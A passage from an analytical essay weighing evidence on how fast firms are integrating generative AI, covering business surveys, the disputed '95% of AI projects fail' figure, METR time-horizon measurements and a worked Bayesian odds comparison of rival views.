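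Spending suggests that most of this use is still light. Rijo reports that people who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month on Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for companies. That is just over 1% of the cost of an employee at $6,000 a month. Their employers already provide and pay for Claude, so price and permission probably aren't limiting their use. The average could include a few heavy users, however, and a cheap tool can still do valuable work.

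The national figures are mixed. The share of American firms using AI grew faster after May 2026 than in the months before, and use at OpenAI's corporate customers accelerated in early 2026. But fewer workers used generative AI for their jobs in August than in May, and the time saved per hour of use had hardly changed by the spring. At most, the stronger models seem to have brought in more firms and increased use at large companies. They haven't yet made each hour of AI use visibly more productive for ordinary workers.

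Timing alone can't settle the matter, because every country and industry got the new models at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. Comparing occupations is more useful, because programming changed a great deal within a year while other office work changed much less. The capability explanation could account for this difference, since the new models probably improved most at programming. But that explanation gets weaker with every month that agents such as Cowork are on sale and most office workers use them lightly.

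### What firms say is holding them back

Firms rarely name the technology itself as the problem. In the British government's survey of early 2025, 71% said they had not identified a need for AI and 60% cited limited skills, according to Aktagon. DSIT reports that just over half of the organisations already using AI felt ready to use it more, but only a third of those planning to start felt ready. Fewer businesses had ethical concerns, but those that did considered them the most significant barrier.

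Barriers seemed lower by June 2026, though the figures aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the questions and the businesses answering them differ. ONS found that 41% of British businesses with 10 or more employees reported no barriers in the previous three months. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, affecting about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Cost affected between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size. Businesses mentioned regulation, employees' concerns and the availability of products less often.

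A YouGov survey of 500 senior British decision-makers found a similar order. MSP Channel's *AI initiatives in UK businesses* (2026) reports that they pointed to a shortage of skilled staff, poor data and departments that don't share information, while only 19% named the technology. Senior managers can see the first three problems themselves, but they may be less able to tell when a model has failed at a task done lower down in the organisation.

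"No identified need" is ambiguous, so this is weaker support for the organisational explanation than it first appears. The answer could come from a roofer who is right that AI can't do the work or from an accountant who hasn't looked. The same problem arises in the US, where the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2023–24 why they had no plans to use AI. The most common reason was that AI wasn't applicable to their business, which could mean that the models weren't capable enough, that the business involved little text or that the owner had never thought about it.

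Many of these answers seem to have been provisional. A year later, twice as many British businesses used AI and far fewer considered it irrelevant, though their work can't have changed that much. Better models may have created new uses, or managers may have discovered existing ones. Discovery is the more likely explanation for why more businesses used AI, because most of them began with tasks such as marketing and administration, which chatbots could already help with in 2024.

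Reported barriers are less informative about deep use. A firm learns how a model fails at handling claims only by trying to give it that work, and most firms haven't tried. A manager still held back by a shortage of skills can't know whether the model would be the next obstacle. Firms that do try may run into problems with the models themselves. Anthropic's prospectus, as Rijo describes it, warns customers about fabricated outputs, changing usage limits and the retirement of models they have built workflows on.

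### The claim that 95% of company AI projects brought no return

*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab, is the most widely quoted evidence that companies have failed to turn AI into results. According to its summary, 95% of organisations were getting no return from $30 billion to $40 billion of spending on generative AI. The figure spread quickly, usually as the claim that 95% of AI projects fail.

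The sample is small and doesn't represent companies in general. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They describe their figures as only directionally accurate. If the 5% success rate refers to the 52 organisations, about three of them succeeded. Even if those organisations were a random sample, which they weren't, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

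The definition of success matters even more. The 95% refers to AI tools built or bought for a specific task. A tool counted as a success only if it got past the pilot stage and its users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers looked for a return about six months after the pilot. A project would count as a failure if it saved employees time without measurably affecting the business, or if it took a year to pay off.

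The 95% failure figure also counts organisations that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated task-specific tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. A quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, so their failure rate was 75%. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, or four in five of those that ran a pilot.

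| | Ran a pilot | Succeeded | Success rate among those that ran a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific AI tools | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 50% | 40% | 80% |

Project NANDA also has an interest in the result. It develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and its report recommends agents that remember and learn. The researchers blamed the failures mainly on tools that didn't retain feedback or adapt to a company's work. Their interest doesn't make this diagnosis wrong. But the problem they describe is at least partly a limit of the technology, which better products could remove, so the diagnosis doesn't fit neatly with the way diffusion-first writers use the number.

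The executive survey by Yotzov and his coauthors is much better evidence about results, and most of its respondents reported no effect on productivity. This doesn't confirm the 95% figure, because many of those firms used AI little or not at all, and an executive who sees no effect on sales per employee isn't reporting a failed project. *The GenAI Divide* supports only the claim that by mid-2025 few of the companies in its sample had turned a specialised AI tool into a measurable gain. It can't show whether the models or the companies were at fault, and it predates the agents of 2026.

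### Is software special, or only first?

Deep use may have begun in software because code is text, programmers can check it with little effort, and the people who use the tools can also build them. If other work lacks these advantages, we can't infer much about insurers from the success of coding agents. But if software was just the first field where models became useful, other industries should follow in a few years.

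The fact that code is text explains the least, since contracts, advertisements and lesson plans are also text. Cheap checking matters much more. Suppose that a task takes an hour by hand and that it takes five minutes to give it to an AI. A programmer can check the result in five minutes by running tests, while a claims analyst needs 40 minutes to reread the file. If the result is wrong, either of them has to do the task by hand after all. The average time per task is then:

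| Share of results that are wrong | Programmer | Claims analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 10% | 16 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 0% | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |

With the weakest model, the programmer finishes in less than half the time, while the analyst loses three minutes. Reducing the errors to 10% makes the same model worthwhile for the analyst, as the capability explanation predicts. But even a perfect model saves the analyst only 15 minutes if someone still has to reread every file. To save more, the insurer must decide which claims no longer need a full check, and it can't do that safely without a record of the model's errors.

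Easy checking also helps improve the models. An AI company can have a model attempt millions of programming problems, test the answers automatically and train it on the results. It can't as easily find out whether a model gave good advice to a customer whose claim will take two years to settle. Because easy checking both improves the models and makes them easier to adopt, the evidence from software can't cleanly separate the two explanations.

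Programmers have an advantage because they can build their own tools, but it is probably temporary. An engineer can connect a model to a company's code without waiting for anyone, while a claims analyst has to ask the IT department. Products such as Cowork are meant to remove this difference by hiding the code from the user. New firms can also avoid the problem by organising around AI from the start. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning, who found that such startups are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. But these startups employ a larger share of engineers, so they are weak evidence that a company without many programmers could do the same.

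The case that software is only the first field to see deep use, and that others will follow, is strongest for work that already has good checks. Accounts have to balance, and an engineer can test a design in a simulation before anyone builds it. Nothing about such work seems to rule out deep use within a few years, once the models are good enough and someone has connected them to the right records. The case is weaker where a person has to sign for the result, mistakes take years to appear, or the work depends on unwritten knowledge.

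Comparing bookkeeping with marketing could help to decide between these explanations. Firms use AI most often in marketing, but an advertisement's quality is harder to check quickly than a set of books. If deep use came first in software because the work can be checked quickly, firms should hand whole tasks over to AI in bookkeeping before they do so in marketing, even though marketing started ahead. If they do so in marketing first, checking matters less than it seems to, and software's lead was probably more a matter of timing.

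## Weighing the evidence, with a worked example

Consumers took up generative AI quickly, most firms have integrated it only shallowly, and deep use came fast in software. Since these observations don't all favour the same view, we need a way to combine them. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, provides one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are how many times more probable someone thinks one view is than another before seeing an observation, and posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

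Counting possible histories shows why the rule works. Imagine 100 histories in which the economy-wide version of the pace-first view is true and 100 in which the diffusion-first view is true. Suppose integration is still shallow in late 2026 in 30 of the economy-wide histories and 80 of the diffusion-first ones. Once we learn that integration is shallow, we cross out the other 90 histories. The odds for the economy-wide version fall from even to 30 to 80, or 0.375. Someone who started with 200 economy-wide histories and 100 diffusion-first ones would be left with 60 against 80, or 0.75. Both people multiply their odds by 0.375, though they still disagree about how likely each view is.

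### Putting numbers on three observations

The probabilities below are illustrations. No survey can supply them, and a reader who finds one implausible can replace it and redo the multiplication.

| Observation by late 2026 | Economy-wide | Laboratory | Diffusion-first | Economy-wide ÷ diffusion-first | Laboratory ÷ diffusion-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast consumer uptake | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
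| Shallow integration in most firms | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Quick deep use in software | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All three multiplied | | | | **0.86** | **2.0** |

Fast consumer uptake has a probability of 0.8 under both pace-first versions, because such a capable product should attract users quickly, though high prices or public distrust could have prevented it. The probability is 0.7 under the diffusion-first view. A free chatbot on a phone people already own avoids most of the delays the view describes, but under that view people also change their habits slowly.

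Under the economy-wide version, the probability of shallow integration is only 0.3, because firms in most industries should integrate AI within a year or two of capable models becoming available. The probability isn't lower because models may have become good enough for most firms' work only recently, if they have at all. Under the diffusion-first view, the probability is 0.8, because slow reorganisation is that view's central prediction. The laboratory version includes almost no predictions about ordinary firms, so its probability of 0.7 is based on the record of earlier technologies. It is slightly below 0.8 because very fast progress might have led a few more firms to integrate AI by now.

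For software, the laboratory version requires deep use inside AI companies at some point, but its mechanism could have started after 2026, so 0.8 seems fairer than 1. The economy-wide version also gets 0.8. The diffusion-first view gets 0.4 as a compromise, because software companies have habits and approval rules like other companies, but their staff can check code easily and build their own tools.

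A reader who began with even odds between the economy-wide version and the diffusion-first view would now give the economy-wide version a probability of 46%. A reader who began with even odds between the laboratory version and the diffusion-first view would now give the laboratory version 67%. One who first gave the laboratory version odds of 1 to 4 would now give it 1 to 2, or 33%. These percentages treat each pair as the only two possibilities. If all three start with a third each, the laboratory version ends at 52%, the diffusion-first view at 26% and the economy-wide version at 22%.

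The 0.86 is too close to 1 to mean much. Raising the economy-wide version's probability of shallow integration from 0.3 to 0.35 would bring the result to exactly 1. A defender who thinks the models weren't good enough might prefer 0.5, which gives 1.43. But a view's probabilities for shallow and deep integration must add up to 1, so deep integration would then have favoured the economy-wide version by only 2.5 to 1 (0.5 against 0.2), instead of 3.5 to 1 (0.7 against 0.2).

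In the laboratory comparison, the ratios for consumer uptake and shallow integration are 8/7 and 7/8, so they cancel, and the whole result of 2.0 comes from software.

### If software was always likely to come first

The diffusion-first 0.4 is therefore the number most worth arguing about. Someone who expects lags of a few years would also expect them to be shortest where adoption is easiest, so 0.6 is more reasonable for them. Much of the evidence of deep use also comes from AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor can accept heavy use there without giving up their view.

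Replacing one debatable number, 0.4, with 0.6 removes most of the laboratory version's lead. The ratio for software drops from 2.0 to 1.33, the economy-wide result falls to 0.57, and the laboratory result falls to 1.33. Starting from even odds, these results give probabilities of 36% for the economy-wide version and 57% for the laboratory version.

Changing only that number slightly favors the diffusion-first view. If lags last a few years rather than decades, shallow integration four years after ChatGPT's release is also somewhat less likely. Lowering its probability from 0.8 to 0.7 brings the results back up to 0.65 and 1.52. A diffusion-first writer can't use the short-lag version to explain software and the long-lag version to explain insurers.

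Deep use also supports every account that predicted it, including one in which research soon runs short of computing power and stops speeding up. Davidson (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, counting METR's assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic accounts of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later.

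The assessment could count as a fourth observation, since the laboratory version predicts a faster pace of research as well as heavy use. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the laboratory result from 1.33 back to 2.0. A much larger ratio is hard to justify, because METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

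### Capability grew about thirtyfold while assisted hours grew by half

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were reaching up to 27 hours by November 2026, about a thirtyfold rise in 20 months. Over roughly the same period, the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI rose by about half, from 4.1% to 6.3%.

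Dividing the growth in time horizons by the growth in the share of work hours doesn't show that capability is growing twenty times as fast as adoption, because the share can't exceed 100% and a time horizon has no upper limit. A thirtyfold rise from 4.1% would be 123%, so this calculation would still have shown adoption falling behind even if Americans had used AI in every hour of work.

Equal multiples on METR's scale also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise since March 2025 has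 been above the half-hour mark, so the flat stretch below it probably doesn't exaggerate that progress. Still, an hour on the scale indicates a level of difficulty, so we can't treat it as an hour of someone's working week.

The scale has also changed. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January and accepted that this slightly changed what it was measuring. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and the November figure comes from newer, harder ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, finds that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 because people differ so much in how long they take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The exact figure of 27 hours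 is therefore much less reliable than the claim that capability on these tasks has grown very fast.

The comparison shows that large gains on software tasks haven't produced a comparably large change in how much AI assists the average worker. This counts against the economy-wide version but has little bearing on the laboratory version.

How much it counts depends on whether the models also improved at ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations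 useful. Even there, models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares estimated METR-style horizons, at 80% success instead of 50%, with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The estimate for the best models in September 2026 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest.

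Some of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to a project, so an employee who knows it well might finish a two-hour METR task much sooner. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete as described. But neither point makes it likely that models improved as much at messy work as at tidy software tasks.

If Naam is right, the forecasts built on METR's trend are too fast, which weakens the pace-first view. But the same finding also weakens the case for slow adoption. If models improved only modestly at ordinary work, we'd expect only a modest rise in use, even from firms that respond quickly. A diffusion-first writer has to choose how much weight to give each of two claims, that firms barely reacted to far better models and that models didn't get far better at real work, because evidence for one is evidence against the other.

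A closer match would compare METR's software tasks with AI use among the people who do such work. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, a quarterly series for computer and mathematical occupations, covers many of these people. We still couldn't divide one scale by the other, but we could check whether their AI-assisted hours start rising faster after a jump in capability, and whether other occupations follow. Bick and his coauthors, writing for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, give a reason to expect a loose connection when they say that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others don't may be as important as understanding what work AI can do.

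### Counting related surveys as separate evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each ratio reflects what an observation adds to the ones already counted. FRED Blog presents rises in weekly work use, assisted hours and time savings as telling "a coherent story". We should expect these measures to agree, because the same people report all three in the same questionnaire. If the panel gradually gained more programmers, all three would rise together.

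Suppose someone treats three such figures from one survey as separate signs of shallow integration, each with a ratio of 0.375. Together they would multiply the odds by 0.053 instead of 0.375. The economy-wide result would fall from 0.86 to 0.12 and appear more certain, but only because the same survey was counted three times.

A second survey with a different sample adds some evidence, because the first could have been wrong. But once one good survey has found shallow integration, another will probably find it too, whichever view is true. The probability of that second finding might reasonably be 0.85 on the economy-wide version and 0.95 on the diffusion-first view, a ratio of about 0.9. Dozens of similar surveys should therefore change our beliefs much less than we might expect from their number.

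The pace-first side can make the same mistake with Anthropic by treating three findings as independent: Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, it leads 26% of the research, and the models are improving twice as fast. If each finding had a ratio of 2, multiplying them would give 8. But all three describe one company in one year, and Anthropic supplied most of the underlying data. Given the first figure, the second is hardly surprising on any view.

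### Mistaking the start of an S-shaped curve for its final speed

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. Early figures say little about how steep the middle will be or where the ceiling lies. Assisted hours are a good example. If the 4.1% belongs to the last quarter of 2024, when FRED's occupational series begins, three quite different paths fit both it and the 6.3% in the spring of 2026:

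| Assumed path | Reaches 10% of work hours | Share in spring 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Late 2028 | 21% |
| S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 20% | Spring 2028 | 19% |
| S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% | Early 2028 | 58% |

All three paths reach 10% within about a year of one another, a gap that a survey with ordinary sampling error could hardly detect. But by 2036, AI assists about a fifth of work on two paths and more than half on the third. A diffusion-first writer who extends the straight line assumes that the slow start is permanent, while a pace-first writer who chooses the highest ceiling assumes that growth will continue until AI is part of all work.

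Consumer use is already well past its slow start, so extrapolating from it risks the opposite error. If use grew by ten percentage points a year, every American adult under 65 would use generative AI by about 2030, but most people who don't use chatbots have no plans to start.

Executives seem to think that the share of firms using AI is also close to its peak. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports their forecasts from seven countries, collected between May and July 2026. On net, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some within three years, and firms in most of the countries expect generative AI adoption to fall. These forecasts deserve some weight, but British firms' adoption far exceeded their earlier plans, and a manager who hasn't yet found a use for AI can't easily predict finding one.

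Forecasters of AI capability have also had trouble with early trends. Ziegler and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from a 50-minute horizon gives about six hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of the figure Kinniment and colleagues report. METR considers an S-shaped curve a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown. It also warns that small changes in early data can give such a curve "wildly different" ceilings.

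A burst of rapid progress can also mislead. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. By March, a new model's estimated horizon was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, and Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original median, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

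### Reading breadth as integration

In the worked example, this error changes the result more than any reasonable disagreement about the probabilities would. Someone who sees that most adults use generative AI, or that nearly eight in ten workers have an employer that uses some form of AI, might conclude that firms have integrated it. They would then record "deep integration" instead of "shallow integration", which raises the likelihood ratio for the economy-wide version from 0.375 (0.3/0.8) to 3.5 (0.7/0.2).

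The economy-wide result rises from 0.86 to 8.0, and the laboratory result from 2.0 to 3.4. Someone with even prior odds would move from 46% to 89% confidence in the economy-wide version without learning anything new about firms.

Even regular use doesn't show that firms have changed how they work. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only a quarter use it every day. An employee can be in the habit of using it weekly at a firm that hasn't changed any of its procedures.

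### Taking credit for what the rival also predicted

Fast consumer uptake is only weak evidence for the pace-first view, however dramatic the charts of ChatGPT's growth look. Its probability is 0.8 on the pace-first view and 0.7 on the diffusion-first view. Learning that consumers took up ChatGPT quickly should therefore move someone from 50% to about 53% in favour of either pace-first version over the diffusion-first view.

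Diffusion-first writers make the same mistake when they cite low adoption among insurers or retailers against the laboratory version. If shallow integration has a probability of 0.7 under the laboratory version and 0.8 under the diffusion-first view, observing it lowers the probability of the laboratory version from 50% to about 47%. The same surveys are stronger evidence against the economy-wide version, whose probability falls from 50% to 27%.

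The habit is hard to break because each camp mostly reads its own predictions. When a forecast comes true, its supporters remember having made it but may never have asked what the other side expected. The simplest protection is to work out the rival view's probability first, ideally with someone who holds that view. Larsen and Kapoor tried this in their workshop and failed to find a near-term disagreement, which suggests that many events of the next few years will have likelihood ratios close to 1.
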